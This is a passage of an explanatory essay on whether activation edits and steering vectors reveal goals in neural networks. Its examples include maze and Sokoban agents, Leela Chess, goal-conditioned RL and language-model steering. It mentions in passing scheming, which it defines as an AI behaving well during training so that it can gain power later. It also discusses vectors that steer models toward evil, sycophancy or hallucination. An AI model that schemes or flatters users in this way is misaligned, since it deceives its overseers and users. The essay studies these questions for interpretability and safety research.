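The network sometimes reassigns boxes to different marked squares even when no one has edited it. This is also a change of plan, because the level isn't solved until each of the four squares has a box.

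### What happens when the editing stops

A plan is easy to change on handmade levels with two obvious routes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own network of the same kind, with 1.29 million weights, and tried similar edits on standard levels from a set designed to be hard. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted over 90 percent of pushes 50 steps ahead.

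They also edited more precisely. If h is the list of activations at a square and p is the probe's list of weights for the desired answer, the probe's score for that answer is h · p, the sum of the products of matching entries. The edited activations are

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²,

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of the weights and α is the score that the experimenter wants. This is the smallest change that raises the score to α, and it does nothing if the score is already that high. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

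The experiment used four probes. The first column of results gives the share of cases in which the network's behaviour changed as intended. The second gives the share in which at least one of the possible alternatives worked, a measure that allows for pushes that would ruin the level.

| What the edit changed | Average case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box moves | 49.3% | 82.5% |
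| Direction in which the player moves | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Box that the player moves next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Marked square that gets the next box | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last row comes closest in this experiment to editing a target, but it concerns only which marked square the network fills next. Even with a perfect score, the network would still have been solving the same puzzle, only filling the squares in a different order.

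The low score also doesn't show that the network's choice of square is hard to edit. The probe for the next square was much less accurate than the one for box movements. Their F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into a number out of 100, were 54 and 86. The network may represent its choice in some other form, or may never choose a square separately from the pushes that lead there.

The most informative result was that the network usually found and followed a better plan once the experimenters stopped pushing it into an inefficient one. On an almost empty level, for instance, they controlled the direction of a box for four steps. When they stopped, the network found a shorter route from the box's new position.

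Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that part of this may have been a malfunction. They edited the activations only at the square that the box or player occupied, so the activations at other squares still contained the old plan, and the mixture may have disrupted the network. However, in levels with two equally good routes, their edits could keep the network on one of them. In one such level, the unedited network took three steps along the right-hand route, then walked back and took the left.

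### Editing the parts that build the plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of the same network, found that a person can read the plan directly from many of the network's 96 channels, without probes. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The paper classifies 59 of the channels as path channels.

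Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, since doing this to a random 37 of them still reduced it by 41.3 percent.

Changing the numbers in these channels also changed the next move. Across 10,000 moves, edits to the box channels made the network take a different action chosen by the experimenters 86 percent of the time, and edits to the player channels did so 53 percent of the time. Edits to channels that hold only the next action worked nearly 100 percent of the time, but they are the least useful for finding a goal because they set the action directly.

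The study also describes how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to make the network choose a worse route. They set up a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13, and wrote most of both into the network's starting activations, stopping each route two squares short of the marked square. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When they stopped the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

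The network lost 0.1 points for every step during training, so shorter solutions scored higher. But it doesn't appear to compare route lengths. It normally finds short routes because routes grow at a limited speed and a short one tends to connect first. The experiment revealed a preference for the first route to connect, without moving any marked square or changing any target. Ordinary levels hide this preference because the first route to connect is usually also the shortest.

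Another edit changed the network's competence rather than its plan or target in the ordinary sense. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded before they reached the far end. In levels with a long zigzag corridor, it failed on boards larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 × 25. Multiplying them by 1.4 on a 40 × 40 board could make the plan circle endlessly.

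Editing the target in Sokoban would require making the network push boxes onto unmarked squares and leave them there once the level allowed it. The obvious place to start would be the eight channels that mainly represent where the marked squares are, because they resemble the 11 cheese channels and the network plans backwards from the squares they represent.

The two studies also differ on whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that it does not compare several plans before choosing one. By 2025 they had found competing routes inside it and concluded that it is a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The edits support this conclusion for plans. The general-purpose search in Wentworth's proposal would also have to build plans for squares that the game had never marked.

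### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The researchers examined the network alone, which proposes a move without that search, to find out whether its internal computation takes later moves into account.

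The researchers used activation patching, copying activations from a slightly altered position in which a different move was best. Copying the activations for a square that matters only later in the best sequence of moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. That choice therefore depends partly on information about later moves.

Before these edits, the network was choosing moves in order to win. The edits disturbed its plan but didn't give it a different aim. An edit that changed the target would have to do something like make the network play competently to keep its pawns, as the commenter on Stockfish imagined. Bush and colleagues also point out that the study looked for evidence of look-ahead without investigating a wider ability to plan.

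### Agents that receive their goal as an input

A failed edit to the maze network or the Sokoban network could mean that the network has no goal or that the experimenter looked in the wrong place, because nobody wrote a goal into either network at a known location. Some reinforcement-learning agents allow a positive control, a test on a case where the answer is already known, because they receive a description of the goal as an input and their designers know exactly how it enters the calculation.

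Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent of this kind that learns without any reward. It has a representation of each place, a list of numbers written ψ(s), and a representation of its goal, ψ(g). It also has a representation φ(s, a) of taking action a in place s. Training makes φ(s, a) similar to the representations of the places that tend to follow. The agent then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

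exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(g) / τ),

where the dot product measures similarity and τ sets how random the choice is.

Suppose τ is 0.2, and the actions "left" and "right" have similarities to the goal of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent is then exp(0.6/0.2), or about 20, times as likely to go left as right, so it goes left about 95 percent of the time. If someone replaces only ψ(g) with the representation of a place to the right, so that the two similarities swap, the agent goes right about 95 percent of the time. This is probably as close as a trained agent will come to having a goal slot, a separable part that holds the goal and can be refilled. How well the agent reaches the new place depends on how much it has learned about the way there.

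In their main interventions, Bastankhah and colleagues edited the representations of places and left ψ(g) unchanged. They used a maze of four connected rooms, and in one experiment they gave a patch of the top right room the same representation as the goal. The agent visited that room far more than it did without the edit. Even when it reached the real goal, it often detoured through the patch on the way.

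In another experiment, they gave every place in one room the negative of the goal's representation, −ψ(g). The agent avoided the room, both while learning and in later tests, and found other routes to the goal. They suggest designers could use such edits to keep an agent out of dangerous areas.

Their mathematics predicts both results. The representations all have length 1, so the similarity of a place to the goal lies between −1 and 1. If training has made φ(s, a) match the average representation of the places that follow, then an agent that maximises φ(s, a) · ψ(g) also maximises

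ψ(s₀) · ψ(g) + γ ψ(s₁) · ψ(g) + γ² ψ(s₂) · ψ(g) + …

on average, where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the places it passes through and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later places count for less. Every step in the altered patch contributes as much as a step at the goal itself, which explains the detours. Every step in the room with negative representations counts against the route.

The agent therefore heads for places whose current representations resemble the goal's, but these representations can be wrong during training. Bastankhah and colleagues interrupted training and moved the agent to a starting point near the real goal. It went to the nearest region whose representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. They also gave a simplified version of the agent an imaginary goal, a random list of numbers that matched no place in the maze. This agent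 explored one room after another, and the representations of the places it had visited became steadily less similar to the goal.

These experiments serve as a control because they show that an agent can visibly change direction without any change to its goal. The edits to places redirected the agent about as visibly as a new ψ(g) would, but the agent still compared every place with the same ψ(g). The edits also took effect while the agent was learning, so its later behaviour reflects both the edits and the training that followed. Replacing ψ(g) after training would be a cleaner test of retargetability.

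### Reading a map and changing it

An experimenter who can decode information from a network may still be unable to change the network's behaviour by editing that information. In the Sokoban studies, the probe for the player's movements predicted them fairly well, but editing with it worked in at most 21 percent of cases, while editing the corresponding channels directly worked in 53 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that merely vary along with the plan. These channels help a probe predict the next move, but changing them has little effect on behaviour.

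The gap is much wider in the language-model agent that Arghal and colleagues studied in 2026. They could decode the agent's map of its grid with about 75 percent accuracy before it reasoned about its move, and about 60 percent afterward. A second probe decoded the agent's plans. After the reasoning, this probe identified the next move 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it identified the next move only 42 percent of the time but did better on longer sequences, getting the first five moves all correct 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

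Most of the study is decoding of this kind. The exception is the preliminary patching experiment, in which the model's move changed only when the experimenters copied all the layers at once. Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7 × 7 grids with no best move in common, and the model had chosen correctly in each grid, so a successful edit should have changed its move.

The experiment covered three layers, one at a time, and four sets of positions in the text, including the grid squares that had changed. None of the 456 attempts switched the move. In 144 control runs, where both grids required the same move, copying did not change the move, so the procedure itself doesn't seem to damage the model.

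Copying all the layers worked at the grid's own symbols and at the last symbol before the answer, but it is a large edit. Information about the grid reaches later parts of the text only through the activations at the grid's symbols, so replacing every layer there has almost the same effect on the rest of the model as typing in the other grid. Replacing every layer at the last symbol before the answer copies over a decision the model had already computed in the other run. These results show that the model's behaviour depends on where the goal is, which changing the prompt would also have shown, but they don't identify a part of the model that holds the target.

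Arghal and colleagues did redirect the model without any editing, by adding a key to the grid. When the grid had no door, so that the key was useless, the model still collected it in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. When one of two equally short routes to the goal had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. They suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. A probe trained only to find the goal square would miss this second attraction, much as editing the cheese channels leaves the mouse's attraction to the corner in place.

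Edits to language models can work when they cover enough of the right components, as Sen Sharma and colleagues' transplants of programming steps did. But each transplant replaced only one step of a longer task. To test whether such an edit can change the final target, an experimenter would have to let the model finish the step and see which task it then completed.

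## Whether steering a network shows that it has a goal

Mini and colleagues concluded from their edits that the maze network contains goal representations that an experimenter can retarget. Their inference has three premises: an edit to the network's activations changes where the mouse goes, the mouse still reaches the new destination with some competence, and the edit is too small to have supplied that competence. From these they infer that the edited activations represent a goal.

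Each premise needs checking. Random edits can also change what a network does, so the experimenter has to try random edits of the same size. In Sokoban, even random vectors sometimes made the network take the longer route. The edit also has to work outside the cases used to tune it. Mini and colleagues chose the value +5.5 by trying a range of values on one maze, then tested it on many others. Finally, an edit to a single activation can still be large, because the new value could be far higher than any the network would compute by itself.

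Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose someone could alter a traveller's memory of which street the station is on. The traveller would walk competently to the wrong street, and the same kind of edit would work for any street in town. But the edit would change the traveller's belief about where the station is and leave the traveller's goal, catching a train, as it was.

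### Beliefs and goals can produce the same choices

Here, a belief is information about the world that a system uses to choose what to do, and a goal is what it uses that information to achieve. Choices depend on both, so an observer who sees only that a system's choices have changed may be unable to tell whether its beliefs or its goals changed.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The value of going to a side is

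p × v,

where p is the probability the mouse gives to finding cheese there and v is how much it values cheese on that side. At first, p is 0.5 and v is 1 on both sides, so the mouse has no preference. An edit to its beliefs could change the probabilities to 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right. The products are then 0.2 and 0.8, and the mouse goes right. An edit to its preferences could instead leave the probabilities at 0.5 and change the values to 0.4 and 1.6. The products are again 0.2 and 0.8.

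The experimenter can distinguish the two edits by putting cheese in plain view on both sides, which raises both probabilities to 1. The mouse with edited beliefs then no longer has a preference between the sides, while the one with edited preferences still goes right. This test works only if the mouse can take in the new evidence. If the experimenter reapplies the edit at every step, the false belief may persist despite what the mouse sees.

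There is good evidence that at least one edit to the maze network changed something like a belief. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze still worked in a maze with different walls and the cheese in the same place. The vector therefore seems to encode the cheese's position and little about the route. Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting it probably removes the network's ability to detect cheese at that position.

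This would also explain why adding the vector did nothing. The network had already detected the cheese, so detecting it again did not make it more likely to go there.

The edit that sent the mouse to a chosen square has a similar explanation. Channel 55 normally contains high numbers where the picture shows cheese, so writing a high number at another square may make the network register cheese there. Mini and colleagues call the channel a goal representation, which is fair if "goal" means the place the mouse has to reach. Saying that the channel makes the mouse want to reach that place is a further claim.

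The top-right vector is harder to explain as a false perception, because there is no object in the corner to see. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But they made the vector by comparing two versions of a maze, one of which had an open path to a higher square, so adding it may give the later layers a false signal that such a path exists.

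### Three other explanations

An edit might also change the mouse's moves directly. If it made "up" and "right" more likely everywhere, the mouse would often end up in the top right corner without representing the corner.

The edit might instead turn off one of two routines the network has learned, one that leads to the cheese and one that leads to the corner. This explanation fits the cheese and corner vectors fairly well. It fits the edits to channel 55 less well, because switching between two routines couldn't send the mouse to many different squares. To do that, the cheese routine would have to take a location as input, and that location would then function much like a target.

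Lastly, the edit may push activations outside their normal range, so that the later layers produce behavior that only looks purposeful. In the maze, the size of the edit doesn't seem to explain its success, because editing several channels worked better than editing one, even when Mini and colleagues used larger values for the single channel.

These explanations make different predictions about what the edited mouse will do:

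| What the edit changed | The walls are different | There is no cheese in the maze | The mouse reaches the marked square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Finds the new route | Still goes to the marked square | Stays, even if it can tell the square is empty |
| A belief about where the cheese is | Finds the new route | Still goes to the marked square | Looks elsewhere once it can tell the square is empty |
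| The moves themselves | Makes the same moves and hits walls | Makes the same moves | Keeps going |
| Which habit is active | Succeeds if the habit suits the new maze | Depends on whether the habit needs cheese | Continues the habit |
| Activations, pushed out of range | Moves erratically | Moves erratically | Has no reason to stop |

Mini and colleagues in effect ran the first check. They edited the network by the same rule in 100 mazes with different walls, putting a high number at the chosen square. The mouse needed different moves in each maze, so the edit can't simply have favoured certain moves. They didn't move walls during a run, but the network chooses each move from the current picture, so moving a wall would be like giving it another maze.

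They also ran the second check by removing the cheese before measuring how well they could send the mouse to each square. The edits still worked to some extent, so they must do more than make real cheese more or less attractive. But this result would be expected whether the edits changed the mouse's goal or a belief.

The third check could separate a goal from a belief, but the paper reports no separate result for it, and this network is poorly suited to it because each training run ended as soon as the mouse reached the cheese. The network therefore never learned what to do after arriving, and we could infer little from seeing it stop or wander off.

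A better experiment would change what the agent has to do with the information. Suppose an agent learns two tasks, approaching cheese and avoiding it, with a signal for which one applies. The experimenter then edits the channel that tracks cheese so that it marks a different square. If the channel holds a belief about where the cheese is, the agent should go to the marked square in the first task and keep away from it in the second. If the channel holds a destination, the agent should go there in both. Outcome devaluation experiments similarly change how much a rat values a food without changing what it knows about the lever.

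### Editing a state inside a language model

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a test of this form on language models in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They wanted to distinguish an edit that changes information the model later uses from one that only pushes the model towards a particular output.

A running total illustrates the difference. Suppose a program has stored 7, and someone changes it to 9. The program should then produce 12 if the next instruction is to add 3, and 18 if it is to double the number. An edit that only made the output "12" more likely would lead to the wrong answer when the instruction is to double.

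Shih and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights to write down the state after each move in a sequence. Each state included a hidden bit, a 0 or 1 that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of one bit, without changing the symbol the model had written, and looked at the next bit it produced.

In the researchers' main model, the next bit followed from the edited state in 80 percent of cases under one set of rules and 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. They also copied in the state from a run that had continued differently. Under the first set of rules, the model's answer then matched the current move in 80 percent of cases and the copied run's continuation in 20 percent.

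The effect could last for several steps. When the model wrote its own record under the second set of rules, it continued from the edited state in about 86 percent of cases at each of the next three steps. The effect persisted less under the first set.

These results are strong evidence that the model stores a state and computes from it. But the state records the puzzle's current arrangement, so it is closer to a belief than to a goal. To test for a goal in the same way, researchers would edit the stored objective, then vary the circumstances and check whether the model chose the action that served the new objective each time.

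### How to make a steering vector

Most steering of language models uses no such known state. The experimenter starts with examples of a behaviour and looks for a pattern in the activations that goes with it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describe a common method:

1. Collect questions that each have one answer showing the behaviour and one that doesn't. For honesty, a question might ask whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer and "No" as the dishonest one.
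2. Give the model each question with the first answer attached, and record the activations in one layer at the position of the answer.
3. Do the same with the second answer, and subtract these activations from the first set.
4. Average the differences over all the questions.
5. When the model answers new questions, add a multiple of this average to the activations in the same layer.

In symbols, the steering vector is

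s = (1/N) × Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)],

where N is the number of questions, a(x, y⁺) is the list of activations for question x with the answer that shows the behaviour, and a(x, y⁻) is the list for the other answer.

Averaging the differences is meant to cancel what is specific to each question. Suppose a layer had only two activations. If one question gives (5, 2) and (3, 4), the difference is (2, −2). If another gives (6, 7) and (4, 5), the difference is (2, 2). The average of the two differences is (2, 0), which keeps only the change the questions share.

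Where the activations are recorded strongly affects how well steering works. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tested three language models on four families of tasks and changed only the source of the activations. The best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the desired behaviour, and the presence of that behaviour in the source text didn't explain their success. A vector taken at such a point could contain an intention, or little more than the next few words.

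### How reliably steering vectors work

Braun and colleagues tested vectors for 36 behaviours, including personality traits, political attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviours, on Llama 2, a language model released in 2023. They measured how much each vector raised the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour, relative to the other answer.

The average effect was positive, but the vector moved the scores in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions. That proportion ranged from 3 to 50 percent, depending on the behaviour. The test used multiple-choice questions on one small, old model, so the numbers may not hold for current systems. Still, a vector that often makes the intended answer less likely does little to redirect the model's competence to a new target.

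The researchers also made each vector in seven ways, for example by adding instructions or worked examples to the questions. No method clearly performed best, but vectors made by different methods for the same behaviour could point in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

A similarity of 0.07 is hard to reconcile with the view that each vector isolates the same goal. Two vectors could still share a component that represents the goal. But if that component makes up the same fraction of each vector and their other components are unrelated, it accounts for only 7 percent of each vector's squared length, and the experimenter would be adding a great deal besides the goal.

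*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that steering worked best for behaviours where the activation differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions. It concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours, because the model doesn't represent them along a single straight line. An unreliable vector therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the corresponding goal.

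### When the push is unnaturally large

Even a reliable vector may work in an unnatural way. Besides editing states, Shih and colleagues studied function vectors, which experimenters make by averaging the outputs of attention heads while a model performs a task. They used one to make the language model Qwen change verbs from present to past tense, and another to make Llama translate English words into Spanish.

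The prompts contained examples with the answers shuffled, such as the Spanish for "cat" next to "dog", so they didn't demonstrate the task properly. For comparison, the researchers took activations from a prompt with the correct examples and copied them into the chosen layer and every later one. They then measured how much of this effect other edits achieved:

| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
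|---|---|---|
| Copy the activations from the correct prompt once | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. It worked, but not by recreating the layer's activations when the model performs the task normally.

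The two models also differed in how much the direction of the vector mattered. In Llama, none of the other vectors of the same size worked well. In Qwen, three other vectors produced 61 to 67 percent of the comparison effect, more than the vector made for the task, while a random vector produced only 18 percent. An experimenter who tested only the intended vector in Qwen would have overestimated how specific its effect was.

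Another experiment suggests that steering affects the output directly. Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but changed which words the model had to use as answers. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't switch with them, and part of it remained tied to the same literal word. By this test, the vector had not given the models a general goal of answering correctly.

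These experiments covered one task and one layer in each model, and converting verbs is hardly a goal in the ordinary sense. But anyone who claims that a steering vector has changed a goal should first check how much larger the vector is than the changes the model makes by itself.

### Goals, roles and styles

A language model can write as a villain, a teacher or a salesman. If a steering vector makes it write villainous things, the vector may have changed its goal, the role it is playing or only its style.

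Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, made vectors for six traits: evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), hallucination (making things up), humour, passion and helplessness. For each trait, they wrote five pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, and used 20 questions with each instruction, which gave 200 responses. They averaged the activations over each response, then subtracted the average for the discouraging instructions from the average for the encouraging ones to get the vector.

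In each of two models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the researchers found three attention heads that largely controlled all six traits. Editing these heads changed the style of the model's writing but had little effect on facts or on how well the model followed instructions, so the researchers call them style modulation heads. This is evidence that a vector labelled "evil" need not install evil aims. If the same three heads control humour and evil, they may determine how a character comes across more than what it is trying to achieve.

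The same study shows that a standard test can overestimate a steered model's competence. Strong steering made the text incoherent, as scored by another AI model. Yet the steered models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed within 0.5 percent of normal for every trait except hallucination. Izawa and colleagues reduced the loss of coherence by editing only the three heads.

Other results suggest that steering can change a role. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic and a judge, to make models less sycophantic. These vectors were made without examples of sycophancy, but selected ones reduced a measure of it 68 percent as much as a vector made specifically to target sycophancy in Gemma, and 98 percent as much in Qwen. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the targeted one, though the paper cautions that different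 directions can still work through the same mechanism. The result is at least a reason not to assume that whatever reduces sycophancy is where a model stores a goal of pleasing people.

A role may itself rest on something like a belief. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes steering as changing how strongly a model's activations favour one concept over its alternative. It measures this in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the log-odds that the current speaker is a villain are −2, the probability is about 12 percent. Steering that adds 2 raises the probability to 50 percent. On this view, steering changes what kind of text the model treats the conversation as, and the villain's aims appear as part of the role.

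An experimenter could separate a change in style from a change in goal or role by having the model act without writing prose, for instance by choosing which files to send to whom. A menacing style wouldn't show in those choices, but a changed goal or role should. The experimenter could then end the role, perhaps by starting an unrelated task. If the model kept working towards the new outcome, the role alone wouldn't explain the behaviour.

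### Steering an agent's actions

There is less evidence from language models that act over many steps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tried to steer an agent's choice of action by adding a direction associated with the target action to the last stretch of its reasoning. The agent switched to that action in 3.6 percent of cases, and a random direction of the same size worked just as often.

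Skipping one component in one layer changed the agent's action in up to 29.2 percent of cases, but this measures disruption, because the change wasn't meant to produce any particular action. Instructions did little better than steering. Telling the agent to disregard reasoning that didn't match the situation changed its action in 5.8 percent of cases and produced the intended action in only 1 percent.

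These failures don't show that the agent had no goal. The paper notes that nobody knows of a direction that steers this model, so there was no positive control. The experiment also tried to change an action directly, whereas an edit to an objective would have to leave the choice of action to the agent.

Arghal and colleagues ran two tests on an unedited grid agent that would also be useful on an edited one. In the first, they mirrored and rotated the grids and swapped the start and the goal, and found no significant difference in the agent's performance. An edit that merely made "left" more likely would fail on a mirrored grid. In the second, they put the goal behind a locked door, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. If an experimenter could edit the agent's target to a new square behind a locked door, and the agent then went to fetch the key, it would be very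 unlikely that the edit had merely pushed the agent towards certain moves. The edit might still have given the agent a false belief about where the goal was.

### Does an edit touch only one thing?

If each part of a network did many unrelated jobs, even a precise edit would have unpredictable side effects. Interpretability researchers long thought that individual neurons, the small units that make up much of each layer, worked this way. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons do fewer unrelated jobs than researchers had thought.

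A neuron in a language model takes in the activations that pass from layer to layer and adds one fixed pattern back to them, multiplied by how strongly it responds. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and researchers didn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses one includes.

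In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responded both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it made "John" more likely.

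Other work broadly agrees. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as the separately trained tools built to replace them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. But they also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models and found that bigger ones need more neurons for each word. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5 percent of its neurons, compared with 37.9 percent for the smallest, but that is still about 20 times as many neurons.

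A steering vector can affect many neurons at once, even if each neuron has a single clear role. Experimenters usually add the vector to activations that feed into all later neurons. If a neuron has input weights w, adding a vector v changes its input by w · v, which is zero only if w and v are exactly perpendicular.

Large vectors make this worse. In one of the models that Shih and colleagues used, each position has 3,584 activations. Two unrelated directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. If the steering vector is 77 times as large as a natural change, its accidental effect on an unrelated neuron's input is about 77 × 0.017 = 1.3 times as large as that of a natural change aimed straight at the neuron. (Language models rescale their activations before neurons read them, which reduces such effects.)

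Editing a single neuron is more precise. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steered models with the patterns that individual neurons add, and this worked about as well as steering with vectors from trained methods. They see a neuron as a steering vector that the model applies to itself in certain contexts.

But a neuron with only one function may still not encode a goal. If a neuron in the maze network only marked the position of the cheese, editing it would change something closer to a belief than to a goal. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If models spread their goals as widely as their facts, an edit to one neuron could have no side effects and still leave most of a goal unchanged.

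### How much a successful edit proves

The best argument for treating steering as evidence of goals accepts the objection that steering may work by changing a network's beliefs. False information about where the station is redirects a traveller only because the traveller is trying to get there. Similarly, if the edit to channel 55 made the network register cheese on an empty square, the mouse going there is evidence that the network pursues cheese. On this argument, the goal lies in whatever uses the channel.

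The argument is stronger when the route is hard. A lamp can redirect a moth, and editing the signals from the moth's eyes presumably could too, but the moth may only be turning towards light. A simple reflex would leave the mouse stuck in a dead end, because the mouse has to go round walls and sometimes move away from the marked square to reach it.

The maze network may not separate beliefs from goals. During training, cheese was the only thing worth reaching, so "the cheese is here" and "go here" always went together, and one set of numbers could represent both. In that case, no experiment on this network could show which of the two the channel represents. An agent that sometimes approaches cheese and sometimes avoids it would need to represent them separately.

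However, an experimenter who can choose any steering vector could supply much of the result through that choice. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 3,584 numbers contains 57,344 bits, slightly more than all 169 route tables for the grid. The result may depend on only a few of those bits, and the experimenter makes the vector from the model's own activations. But each new behaviour requires a new set of examples that already show it. Editing the cheese channel doesn't require such examples, because the rule that works for one square also gives the edit for the next.

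For that reason, the maze edits are better evidence of a goal than the language-model vectors. The edits support the modest claim that the network pursues cheese, even if they didn't give it a different thing to pursue. Changes in role, style or output explain the language-model results so far at least as well as changes in goals do. If an edit made an agent head for a key it had no other use for, and keep going after finding its usual reward on the way, that behaviour would be much harder to explain without a changed goal.

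## Goals that no small edit can change

Some chess programs never fail to win a won endgame, and if any chess program has the goal of winning, surely these do. Endgame tables record, for every position with up to seven pieces, whether the player to move can force a win. According to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, from the chess site Lichess, engines use one set of tables to decide which endgames to aim for and another to finish the game from there.

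To build the tables, a computer starts from the positions in which one player is already checkmated. It finds the positions that lead to these, then works backwards until it has covered them all. The aim of the game enters only at the start, as a list of final positions, and no part of the finished tables holds it. A new aim needs new tables. In antichess, for example, players try to lose all their pieces, and a programmer's count in *7-men Syzygy attempt* puts the number of tables needed for seven-piece positions at 20,510. (Antichess also has different rules, so the new aim is only part of the reason.)

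A small edit to the program that reads the tables could make it always pick the worst-rated move, and it would then lose to anyone trying to win. Another could make it play for a draw. But the tables record only the results of best play, so they help little with most other aims, such as keeping as many pawns as possible. The program therefore fails the condition of many targets, as does the grid table that someone can rotate towards another corner.

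The objection that the program has no goal because it only looks up stored answers wouldn't apply to a specialist that follows a method. Beginners, for example, learn a short method for checkmating a lone king with a king and a rook. The rook confines the enemy king to one part of the board, and the player's own king approaches until the two kings face each other. The rook then gives check, which drives the enemy king back a row. The player repeats this until the enemy king is trapped at the edge, moving the rook away along its row whenever the enemy king attacks it.

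A program that follows these rules is compact, uses the same rules in every position and works against any defence. Every rule helps bring about checkmate, but none contains checkmate as a separate item that someone could replace, and changing a rule would mostly make the program play badly. This program is a better candidate for having a goal than the navigation program with no destination, which passes the test. So failing the test doesn't show that a system has no goal.

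### Clean and messy goal-directedness

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith makes a distinction that helps explain such failures. It comes from his report on scheming, which means an AI behaving well during training so that it can gain power later. A system with "clean" goal-directedness has a goal slot and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. The engine includes a model of the world and the ability to reason about how to achieve the goal. In a system with "messy" goal-directedness, what looks like pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations set off, so it is hard to separate the system's goals from its beliefs and skills.

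Carlsmith admits that he isn't fully clear about the distinction and treats it as a spectrum, with people somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do almost any task described to them, often on the first try. But they may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and a bond trader may rely on instincts that would fail in a cryptocurrency market.

If someone changes the contents of a clean system's goal slot, the engine should immediately work towards the new goal. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny adjustment could give a messy system a new goal, because many heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention would have to change together.

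One of his examples shows how values can affect competence. Bob cares deeply about animals and takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, while Fred doesn't care about animals and loves the work for its own sake. They are equally clever and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob handles the animals more gently and his horror distracts him. Suppose an edit made Bob want to do the work as efficiently as possible without changing his compassion. He would still do it worse than Fred. By the standard of the retargetability test, the edit would have failed to preserve competence, although Bob plainly had goals before and after it.

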